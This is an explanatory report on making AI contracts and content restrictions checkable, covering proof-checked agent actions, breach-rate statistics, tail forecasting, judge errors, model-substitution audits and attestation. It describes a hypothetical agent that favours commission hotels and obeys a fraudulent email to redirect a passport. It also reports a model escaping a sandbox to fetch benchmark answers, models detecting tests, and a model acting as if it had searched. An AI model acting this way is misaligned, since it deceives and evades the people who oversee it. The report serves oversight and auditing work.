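A fixed list of permitted actions can be clumsy. Whether a 900-euro hotel booking is acceptable, for example, depends on what the agent has already spent and what fees may follow. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which the agent must supply, before each action, a mathematical proof that the action will keep to the contract. A program called the Airlock carries out the action only if it has checked the proof and found it valid. Checking a proof is routine even if finding it is hard,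 just as a finished sudoku is easier to check than to solve.

In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may have been built to favour the agency. The two sides sign a contract with these terms:

- The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport may go only to the designated consulate.
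- Every hotel the agent books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The agency earns 300 euros, held in escrow and separate from the travel budget, once all three nights have confirmed bookings and the consulate has granted the visa.
- If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

Before work begins, both sides use remote attestation to confirm that the Airlock is running the agreed software. The Airlock then takes custody of the passport and the escrow. The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools.

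#### One booking, step by step

Suppose the agent wants to book the Hotel Aurora for the first night at no more than 900 euros. It sends the Airlock that request with a proof attached. The Airlock, not the agent, determines what must be proved, based on the contract, a description of what the booking tool can do, and what the agent can see.

Write *C*(*s*) for "situation *s* keeps to the contract" and *D*(*s*, *s′*) for "according to the tool's description, this action could lead from *s* to *s′*". The core of the statement is:

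> For every *s* that fits what the agent can see and satisfies *C*(*s*), and for every *s′* with *D*(*s*, *s′*), *C*(*s′*) holds.

The proof must therefore cover everything the agent can't see and every outcome the description allows, including moments when the booking is half complete. The agent must also prove that the description covers this action. Otherwise there might be no *s′* to consider, and the statement would be vacuously true.

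The proof here is simple arithmetic. The agent has committed nothing so far, the tool caps the charge at 900 euros including fees, and 900 is less than 2,000. The hotel's recorded rating is 8. The Airlock accepts the proof and makes the booking. A second night at the same price would bring the total to 1,800 euros. No valid proof could exist for a third, so the agent would have to find somewhere cheaper.

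#### What happens when the agent misbehaves

The agent in the example is not trustworthy. It first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the proof fails because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It tries for a higher rating by asking again, but gets the same 5 because the Airlock has stored the first answer.

Later the agent downloads an email, supposedly from the visa office, with instructions to send the passport to a new address. The agent tries to comply, but the Airlock refuses because the address is not the consulate's. This check works without detecting that the email is a fraud. The agent then claims its fee while the visa is still pending, and that proof fails too. Once the consulate has granted the visa, the same claim succeeds and the Airlock pays the agency. The family can't block the payment, so the contract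 also protects the agency from a client who refuses to pay for finished work.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold throughout for any agent, including a malicious one. They have written the theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They have not yet measured how often real agents would find the necessary proofs in time, or how much extra computation this would take. If an agent can't find a proof for an acceptable booking, it can't book the hotel for the family.

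### What these guarantees assume

The guarantees require no trust in the agent, but they do require trust in nearly everything around it.

*Complete mediation* means that the agent can affect the world only through the monitor. This is hard to arrange. Constantin recalls that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox, an environment meant to confine it, and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Information can also leak through the agent's language model, because if an outside company runs the model, that company receives whatever the agent reads. The travel contract keeps the passport's contents from such a company by never showing them to the agent.

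The tool descriptions also have to be accurate. Suppose the booking tool's description caps the charge at 900 euros, but the hotel can add a 60-euro resort fee afterwards. The agent's proof would be valid, but the family could still go over budget. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who is responsible for each such assumption. For example, a payment company might agree to enforce the cap. The outcome guarantee would then depend partly on that company's ordinary promise.

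Finally, the contract has to express what the parties want. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine one that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so the agent can satisfy every clause and still deliver a useless trip. Their main example also has a gap, because it caps spending without requiring the agent to economise. Nothing prevents the agency from choosing 900-euro rooms when good ones cost 200 euros.

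Automating the drafting can introduce subtler mistakes. In one of Moon and Varshney's experiments, a language model had to fit a new program to a template of safety rules that didn't suit the program. The model left one of the template's records permanently empty. One rule required every entry in that record to be permitted. Because there were no entries, the rule always held, and the proof passed every automatic check even though it protected nothing.

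### Why this does not reach what a model says

Speaking is also an action, so a contract of the same kind could require the app to get the monitor's permission for each of Vance's replies. But the monitor would have to decide whether each reply was sexual, which is the same problem a filter has. Amer and colleagues prove that, for undecidable rules, a monitor can do no better than a filter when the violation consists of delivering a forbidden text. Moon and Varshney likewise exclude truthfulness and manipulation from what their method can guarantee.

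Proof-Carrying Contracts do have a way to handle judgements. The hotel ratings come from an "expert", a language model with a fixed prompt that assesses photos and reviews, and both sides agree in advance to accept its ratings. Vance's contract could appoint an expert on sexual content in the same way, and the company could then guarantee that the app will never speak a reply the expert has marked as sexual. An explicit scene that the expert failed to mark would still comply, as it would under a licence that defines a breach as whatever the filter flags. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a hotel could write its description to get a high rating. A subscriber could similarly word an explicit scene so that the expert doesn't mark it as sexual.

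Vance can still get firm guarantees about what the app does with her voice. The company can build it so that it never places a phone call as her, never exports an audio file, and never uses her voice on an account that has not passed an age check. Software can recognise each of these actions without interpreting a conversation, although the last rule is only as reliable as the age check.

A bank might want the supplier of its customer-service bot to promise that the bot will never move a customer's money or give investment advice. The supplier can guarantee the first by giving the bot no tool for making transfers, but it can't guarantee the second in this way, because the bot can give advice just by writing text, which it has to do to answer customers.

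## Estimating how often the promise will be broken

A deployer that can't make a forbidden reply impossible can still test its product and promise that such replies will be rare. Suppose Nora Vance's app grows to 10 million conversations a month in her voice. Before she renews the licence, the company runs 3,000 test conversations, none of which turns sexual, and wants to tell her that the problem is solved.

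### What a clean test proves

Call the true breach rate *p*. Each test conversation stays clean with probability 1 − *p*, so if the tests are independent of one another, all *n* of them stay clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

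> *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 520 clean tests, the exact formula gives 0.57%, or one conversation in 174.

For the company's 3,000 tests, the limit is 0.1%. Out of 10 million conversations a month, up to 10,000 could therefore be sexual ones in Vance's voice, even though no test produced one. The real number may be far lower, even zero, but these tests can't show that.

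| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the breach rate | Breaches a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 57,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| 600 million | 1 in 200 million | 0.05 |

To support an expectation of at most one breach a month, the company needs about 30 million tests without a breach, equal to three months of the app's traffic. Even with an average of one breach a month, only 37% of months would have none. For a 95% chance of a clean month, the rate has to be about one breach in 200 million conversations. Showing that takes nearly 600 million clean tests, equal to almost five years of the app's traffic.

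These figures assume that the company counts every failure. One breach among the tests raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If engineers then fix the fault, they have a new system and should restart the count.

### What test suites can certify

Researchers often test models with published suites of prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) audits eight of these suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. The audit is a calculation from the suites' sizes and assumed breach rates, so it shows the most that a test that finds no breaches could establish.

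Whether a test suite catches a behaviour depends on how common the behaviour is. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in 100 will almost certainly fail at least once on AdvBench, a widely used suite of 520 prompts, but at a rate of one in 1,000 it has a 59% chance of finishing without failing. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep that chance below 5% for a model that misbehaves on one prompt in 100, but none is large enough to do so at one in 1,000.

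Kaur also calculates how far a test with no breaches should shift someone's opinion between two possible breach rates, one twice the other. Finding no breaches in 520 prompts favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by nearly 14 to 1, which is substantial evidence, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical ceiling. A test of that size can't produce even a 2-to-1 shift for behaviour rarer than about one in 72,000, and Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger suites. The ceiling is somewhat low for a large company, but even a million prompts would be only a thirtieth of the breach-free tests needed to support Vance's figure of one breach a month.

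Many suites also provide less evidence than their size suggests, because their tests are variations on a much smaller number of templates. If 3,000 tests come from 120 templates with 25 variations each, and results within a template are mildly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), then by Kaur's formula they are equivalent to only about 880 independent tests.

Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence per attempt. In Kaur's illustration, a testing campaign would break 90% of badly protected systems and 10% of well-protected ones. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean results from prompts aimed at a one-in-1,000 behaviour. The whole campaign counts as one test, however many messages the attacker sends, because each message builds on the last. The company also has to try the same attackers on a system it knows to be weak. Otherwise, it can't tell whether they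 failed because the app was strong or because they were unskilled. A campaign is a good way to find out whether somebody can break the restriction, but not how many subscribers will.

### Provable bounds for a single prompt

The methods above consider only whether the model's answers are clean. Someone with access to the model's token probabilities can prove more about an individual prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats the possible replies to one prompt as a tree, in which each branch is a possible next token with a known probability. A program explores the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm. When a partial reply meets the agreed definition of harmful, the program adds that branch's probability to a running total. It leaves most of the tree unexplored, but unexplored branches can only add to the total,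 so the true probability of harm is at least that total.

Researchers asked a small Llama model for the best ways to rob a bank. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, which showed only that the probability of one was between zero and 10%. With the same budget, a tree search proved that the probability was at least 1.3 in a million.

A result like this refutes "never" before anyone observes a breach, but it may not matter in practice. For another model and prompt, the proven minimum probability was about 2 in 100 trillion. If that were the actual probability and 10 million people sent the prompt every month, the first breach would take more than 360,000 years on average. Vance needs a small upper limit on the probability, and Nazeri and colleagues still rely on ordinary sampling for that, which requires an enormous number of tests. Their bounds also cover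 only one prompt at a time, while her subscribers write millions of different ones.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that draws a refusal 99 times in 100 will probably pass an ordinary test, even though it is far more dangerous than one that never fails. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use this difference to predict failures that no test has yet produced. Their method has four steps:

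1. For each prompt in a sample of, say, 1,000, estimate the probability *p* that the model's reply will show the forbidden behaviour. This takes either many repeated replies or a calculation from the model's token probabilities.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima such as record floods, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line.
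4. Extend the line to find how risky the worst prompt in 100,000 is likely to be.

In a hypothetical case, the riskiest 1% of prompts each have at least a 1.1% chance of producing a breach, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 6.6% chance. Those probabilities correspond to scores of −1.5 and −1.0. If the score keeps rising by half a point each time prompts become ten times rarer, the worst prompt in 10,000 has about a 19% chance, and the worst in 100,000 about 37%. The company would have good reason to expect breaches even if its test had produced none.

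Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Their forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they used 1,000 prompts to forecast the chance of at least one bad reply in a much larger deployment, they were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Forecasts this rough are useful for deciding whether to delay a launch, but very imprecise for a contract. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular forbidden sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of saying the same thing.

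The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source and that users don't change their approach in response to the model. The largest extrapolation tested was a thousandfold. Vance has 10 million conversations a month, so the company would need at least 10,000 representative test prompts to forecast one month within that range.

#### Later tests of the method

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) judge more broadly whether a reply is harmful, rather than looking for a single forbidden sentence. They first showed that trying each request only once can miss many harmful answers. One small Llama model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

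To reduce the number of samples needed, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then corrected the estimates for the alteration. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights, which a company that rents its model doesn't have. They also found that innocent rewording could greatly change the risk. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A company that tests only one wording of each request can therefore badly misjudge its risk.

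The most damaging test so far comes from *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026). They took real user prompts marked as toxic and used the forecast to predict the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

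One cause is that a small sample may lack a rare type of prompt that is much riskier than the rest. If one conversation in 100,000 on Vance's app uses slang the filter doesn't recognize, a 10,000-prompt test will probably contain none, and the line will describe only the other conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. It also helped on the toxic prompts, though less.

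Other researchers concentrate their tests where failures are likely. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that plain sampling needs about 10 million tests to measure a one-in-100,000 failure rate to within roughly 10%. They found that failures cluster on a few inputs. In one set of school maths problems, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. By testing such inputs more often and correcting for the oversampling, they needed up to 156 times fewer tests. A reduction that large would cut Vance's 30 million tests to about 190,000. But maths templates have a short list of variables and a known right answer, and nobody has a similar list of variables for flirtation.

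*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also works on closed models, estimating the probability of extreme behaviour from as few as 200 queries. The estimates apply to prompts generated by a program, and the paper cautions that they don't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives another reason to distrust small samples. An apparent change in how heavy a model's tail of toxic replies was, measured with 2,000 prompts, shrank thirtyfold when measured with 30,000.

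### A forecast checked against real conversations

The evidence closest to Vance's problem comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the final reply and had a new model write a replacement. An automated grader counted the forbidden replies. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with it and compared the two rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

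Sexual content was one of their categories:

| Model | Predicted, per 100,000 replies | Observed, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.8 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

None of these predictions is off by more than a factor of 2.4, which is far better than the forecasts from the riskiest prompts. But all three were wrong about whether the rate would rise or fall from the previous model. Across all categories, most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor worked about as well overall, but the simulation did better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

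At GPT-5.4's observed rate, about 11,000 of 10 million replies would include forbidden sexual content. Vance's app might do much better with a strict filter on her voice, or it might do worse because people use companion apps for romance. The company should not assume that a well-known model starts out near one breach in a million.

Williams and colleagues also found that rates often changed more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the product. They acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations will probably not include a failure that happens once in 10 million.

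### Why the real rate can differ

Breaches can become more common without any change in the model, because users adapt. Suppose a model has 10 million conversations a month, 100 of them are deliberate attacks, and one attack in ten works. That makes ten breaches a month, yet a random sample of 3,000 conversations has only about a 3% chance of including even one attack. If a working trick spreads and the number of attacks rises to 10,000, there will be 1,000 breaches a month. The company should therefore test ordinary use and attacks separately. It can measure how often a given type of attack succeeds, but it can only guess how many people will try it.

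**Test prompts differ from real ones.** Kaur compared two popular test suites with 9,089 real user messages and found the suites' prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. A clean result on one kind of prompt does not limit the breach rate on another unless the two can be shown to be alike. The real messages came from ordinary use, so the suites may still resemble what attackers write.

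**The automated judge makes mistakes.** Nobody can read millions of test conversations, so companies use a language model to label them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the relation between the true breach rate and the rate the judge will report:

> reported rate = *f* + (*t* − *f*) × true rate

In this formula, *t* is the share of breaches the judge catches, and *f* is the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags. A judge might catch 95% of breaches and wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 1,000. If the true breach rate is one in a million, that judge will flag about 10,000 of Vance's 10 million conversations, of which only nine or ten are breaches. People can read 10,000 conversations and discard the false alarms.

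Missed breaches are harder to deal with. If the judge catches only half of them, a clean run of 3,000 tests is consistent with up to 20,000 breaches a month, twice as many as before. To measure what the judge misses, people have to label a separate set of conversations, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. By the same 3/*n* rule, showing that the judge misses no more than 1% of breaches requires it to catch all of about 300 known breaches. These should include breaches that use code words and breaches in other languages. The company also has to repeat the measurement when it changes the model, because a judge's error rates can depend on what it is reading, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains. The judge has to be separate from the app's output filter, because the filter can't count the breaches it misses.

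**Models can behave differently under test.** Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell test transcripts from real ones. It recognised at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests, and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. A model that can tell the difference may be more careful during tests, in which case even 600 million clean tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves with subscribers. Replaying real conversations largely removes the clues. In the simulated deployments, the model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real use.

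### A rate guarantee the evidence can support

The longer version of Vance's clause limited forbidden conversations to one in a million and ten a year. At the app's new size, the first limit would allow 120 a year, so the cap of ten is now much stricter, equivalent to one in 12 million. The company would need about 36 million clean conversations to support the cap. It could still agree to pay whenever it exceeds the cap, but it would be selling Vance insurance with little evidence about how often it will have to pay.

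It could back the rate in stages. Before launch, it replays 300,000 recent conversations with the new model. If all the new replies are clean, the 95% limit is one in 100,000, though the company should promise a few times more than that, given how far OpenAI's forecasts missed. After launch, real conversations take the place of tests. The app holds three million of them in about nine days, and if a reliable judge and human reviewers find no breach, the company can tighten the promise to one in a million. A clause along these lines might read:

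> In ordinary use of the current version, at most one in a million conversations in Vance's voice will contain forbidden behavior. Each month the company will check a random sample of real conversations, correct for the judge's measured errors, and report the number checked, the breaches found and the 95% upper limit on the breach rate. If the company changes the model, the filter or the instructions, the promised maximum returns to one in 50,000 until the company has repeated the check.

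The monthly check should use a confidence sequence, a running statistical limit that stays valid however often someone looks at it. Otherwise the company could keep checking until it got a flattering result by chance.

The promise needs a separate term for attacks, because a promise covering only "ordinary use" would let the company dismiss every embarrassing recording as an attack. The company could promise that no more than a stated share of independent campaigns by skilled testers will succeed, and keep the 24-hour deadline for blocking any attack method that becomes public. Zero successes in 30 campaigns would support a limit of about 10%. That limit is affordable to test, but it would not reassure Vance if thousands of people try to break the model.

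The company's true breach rate also needs to be somewhat below the promised limit. If the true rate is one in a million, the company will average ten breaches a month but exceed ten in about four months out of ten by chance. To stay within ten in 95% of months, it needs a true average of about six, and even that assumes breaches are independent. The company must also store enough conversations to check for breaches. Epic could not have made a promise like this about its Darth Vader character, because the system did not store the character's conversations.

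## How an outsider can check

The company that profits from Nora Vance's voice would also write the monthly report in her new clause. Its staff would choose the sample, run the judge and count the breaches. Vance can't listen to subscribers' conversations, she won't notice when the company changes the model, and the company holds the only logs. The performers who licensed their voices to Meta had no better way to check until a newspaper ran its own tests.

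### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What Vance can learn | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | How the app behaves in her own chats and in recordings that people share | Nearly everything that happens in private |
| A test account from the company | How the app handles thousands of planned conversations, including ones that would get a subscriber banned | Special treatment, if the software recognises the account |
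| Conversation logs | What subscribers asked for and what the app said | Anything the company never recorded, deleted or held back |
| Safeguard settings | The instructions, the filter's threshold and the rules for bans | Whether the live app uses those settings |
| Model weights | How probable a given reply is, and how the model behaves with no filter | The filter, the instructions and the subscribers |

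Vance would learn more from the logs than from the weights, though companies guard the weights most closely. An auditor with the weights can calculate the probability of a particular reply, but can't tell from reading billions of numbers what subscribers will get the app to say.

An auditor can learn more by combining different kinds of access. For example, the settings might show that the filter skips replies shorter than five words. The auditor could then use a test account to see whether a subscriber can build an explicit scene out of short replies, and search the logs to see whether anyone has. The auditor should also buy ordinary subscriptions under other names, so that the company can't treat the auditor's accounts differently. The licence has to permit this testing, because an app's terms of use may forbid it.

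### Why a test result expires

A test result applies only to the system that was running on the day of the test. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that evaluation results may no longer be valid once somebody modifies the model. The company can also change the app's behaviour without modifying the model. One new line in the instructions, such as "be warmer and lecture less", might be enough to make the app more permissive about romance. OpenAI's changes to its product partly explain the swings in its rates of forbidden replies.

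Two users may also get different systems on the same day. The company might run a stricter filter in one country, give paying customers a larger model, or try a new version on 5% of accounts. After Meta tightened its role-play rules for minors, a test that found no violations on a teenager's account would have shown little about an adult's.

The company may not know which model it is running. If it rents its model through a hosting service, the host can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. The company will then report to Vance in good faith but be wrong about which model handled those requests.

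Contracts can slow these changes down. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, offers template clauses for businesses that buy AI. One lets the buyer stay on a chosen model version for 12 months and requires the supplier to give 90 days' notice before withdrawing it. Bridge and colleagues expect suppliers to object to the cost of keeping old versions running. Vance has no contract with the supplier, so her licence would have to require the company to obtain such a clause.

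### Detecting a substituted model

Some sellers of model access appear to swap models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model offerings from three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where it comes from. The test, called fingerprinting, compared the style of the answers with that of known models. Eleven offerings failed, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Measured harmfulness also changed, in some cases to nearly twice the official score.

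These were unofficial resellers, so their failure rate is weak evidence about large cloud providers. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a fingerprint is evidence of which model is running but not proof, and that a service that passes may later change models.

A dishonest provider can make detection harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests detection methods against providers that use a different model for a random subset of requests, store the real model's numbers less precisely, or evade benchmark tests.

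Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tackle the case where the provider swaps only a fraction of replies and the auditor sees nothing but text. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and works out how surprising each word of a reply is to it, where a less probable word is more surprising. Each reply then gets a score:

> *z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

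An honest provider may use an unusual temperature, which shifts all the scores together. So the auditor first finds the temperature that centres the scores on zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. The provider fails if the count exceeds a limit set by running the real model under many legitimate settings. In one of the four test setups, the limit was seven replies out of 200.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees. When a different model answered 10% of requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. But it had trouble detecting one model's immediate predecessor. In one setting, it caught that substitution no more than 7% of the time, even when the older model answered a quarter of the requests.

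The method also raises false alarms, and it wrongly flagged the worst-affected honest provider in 6.9% of audits. At that rate, a company audited monthly would have a better than even chance of at least one false alarm a year, so an alarm should lead to questions before penalties. One provider that openly added its own instructions to every conversation failed 79% of audits in one setup and 99% in another. Vance's app would also add instructions, to give its character a personality, so her auditor would need a copy of them. The auditor would also need the model's weights, which rules out the method for most closed models.

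### Proofs that the provider supplies

A cooperative provider can offer better evidence. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider attaches a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations to the model's output. A checker can use the fingerprint to detect a changed model, a changed prompt or reduced numerical precision.

Cryptography can provide a stronger check. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to one model and then prove that this model produced each response. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best proofs of a related kind took thousands of times longer than running the model normally. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec,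 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

Proving every reply would still be far too expensive, but the company could prove a sample. If it first committed to all its replies and the auditor then picked one in 1,000, the proofs would add roughly 7% to 10% to the cost of running the model. They would show that the promised model wrote those replies, but not that the replies were free of the prohibited behavior.

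### Remote attestation, step by step

*Remote attestation* is a cheaper way to confirm what software a machine is running, provided the outsider trusts the maker of the hardware. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied it to safety filters. For Vance's app, it would work like this:

1. The company puts the filter inside a small wrapper program that every message to and from the model must pass through. It publishes the wrapper's source code.
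2. It loads the wrapper into an *enclave*, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's own operating system can't read or alter. The platform computes a *measurement* of the loaded program. This is a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The company adds its private material, such as the character's instructions. The measurement doesn't cover this.
4. When the app replies, the wrapper computes a second hash from the subscriber's message and the reply. The platform puts both hashes in a report and signs it with a key that the company can't reach. Certificates trace the key to the platform's supplier, such as Intel or Amazon.
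5. The outsider checks the signature against the supplier's certificate, the measurement against one computed from the published code, and the second hash against the conversation.

The second hash is needed because ordinary attestation certifies what software is installed but not what the machine computes afterwards, as *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) explains. Jin and colleagues tested their own system by tampering with the filter, the signed report or the reply, and the checks caught all 210 attempts. Generating a reply took 25% to 38% longer than usual, and the server cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent.

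The outsider still has to trust somebody. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the evidence depends on, among other things, the quality of the enclave, an up-to-date list of approved software and the hardware vendor's systems.

#### A filter that runs and a filter that works

In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, a filter called Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was harmless. The system would have issued a valid proof for every unsafe reply the filter missed. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety, partly because a dishonest developer can study the public filter and find ways around it.

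Their wrapper ran in the enclave, but it called Llama Guard over the internet through another company's service. The proof showed that the wrapper had sent the text to that service, but the outsider had to trust the service to run the right filter. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that attestation proves which code is running but doesn't prove that the code is benign.

Vance therefore needs a test of how well one version of the filter works, and attestation that the live app runs that version. If the attested measurement changes, she knows that the old test result no longer applies.

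She also needs somebody to check the proofs. Jin and colleagues let the user request a proof, but a subscriber who wants an explicit scene won't complain that the filter was off. The company could send the signed reports to Vance's auditor, who would see hashes but no conversations. But the company could run a second server with no filter and send no reports from it. To prevent this, it could encrypt the file that contains her voice so that only an enclave with the approved measurement can unlock it, and destroy every other copy. A third party could also run the enclave, as Ciliberto and colleagues suggest for their contracts.

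### Privacy, secrecy and the middle routes

Subscribers tell a companion app things they might not tell a spouse, and they haven't agreed to let an actor's lawyer read them. Each extra copy could also leak. Even a promise to keep no copies is hard to check. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) recounts that in November the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several AI hosting services, some involving requests marked for no retention. OpenRouter, which routes requests to such services, then removed 125 offerings from its no-retention list.

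Open code, as in Jin and colleagues' design, would expose the company's instructions and filter, which are valuable to competitors. An attacker with a copy of the filter could also practise on it in private. The company could instead show the code to an auditor, who would confirm the measurement to Vance without publishing anything.

One compromise that Bridge and colleagues describe is an independent auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement. Their model clause allows one audit a year, additional audits after an incident, and interviews with staff. Suppliers often offer a general security report instead, but according to the toolkit, this may not cover risks specific to AI. An auditor whom the company picks and pays each year has a reason to please it, so Vance should ask to choose the auditor jointly, for a fixed term of several years.

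The auditor, not the company, should draw any sample of the logs. Before the draw, the company can give the auditor a hash of the whole log, so that any later edit can be detected. Software can then remove names, addresses and workplaces from the sample, although a long enough conversation may still identify the speaker. Because small samples will miss rare breaches, the auditor can also run a separate judge program over the full log on the company's machines and take away only the counts.

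Vance could then receive agreed statistics, such as the number of conversations, the confirmed breaches and the minutes the filter was down, split by version, country and account type. To catch missing logs, the auditor could compare the logs' total length with the minutes of app-generated speech on the company's cloud bills.

#### An evaluator on the developer's terms

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently worked under conditions of this kind, though it was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research rather than content restrictions. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

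Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on them.

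METR used that freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

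Readers learned that an independent group disagreed with the company, but they couldn't fully check the group's reasoning. Vance could accept similar terms if her auditor is always allowed to tell her when the company has withheld something and whether it affected the result. She should not let the company redact the breach count.

### An audit schedule for Vance's voice

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
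| Before launch | The auditor runs 5,000 agreed conversations, and skilled testers attack the app for two weeks. The company records the exact model, instructions and filter. |
| Before each change | The company gives 14 days' notice, and the auditor repeats the agreed conversations. An urgent safety fix may go live at once, with a retest within five days. |
| Every month | The company delivers the agreed statistics. The auditor holds 200 conversations through ordinary subscriptions in different countries. |
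| After a suspected breach | The company tells Vance within 24 hours and preserves the conversation. |
| Throughout | The company keeps conversations for 90 days. It keeps confirmed breaches, version records and filter scores for three years. |
| If a check fails | Vance may suspend the voice. The app must stop using it within an hour. |

The changes that trigger a retest have to include a new supplier, a new filter threshold, a memory feature and a launch in another country. Repeating every test each time would burden a company that edits the model's instructions daily, so the parties might agree on a shorter test for small edits.

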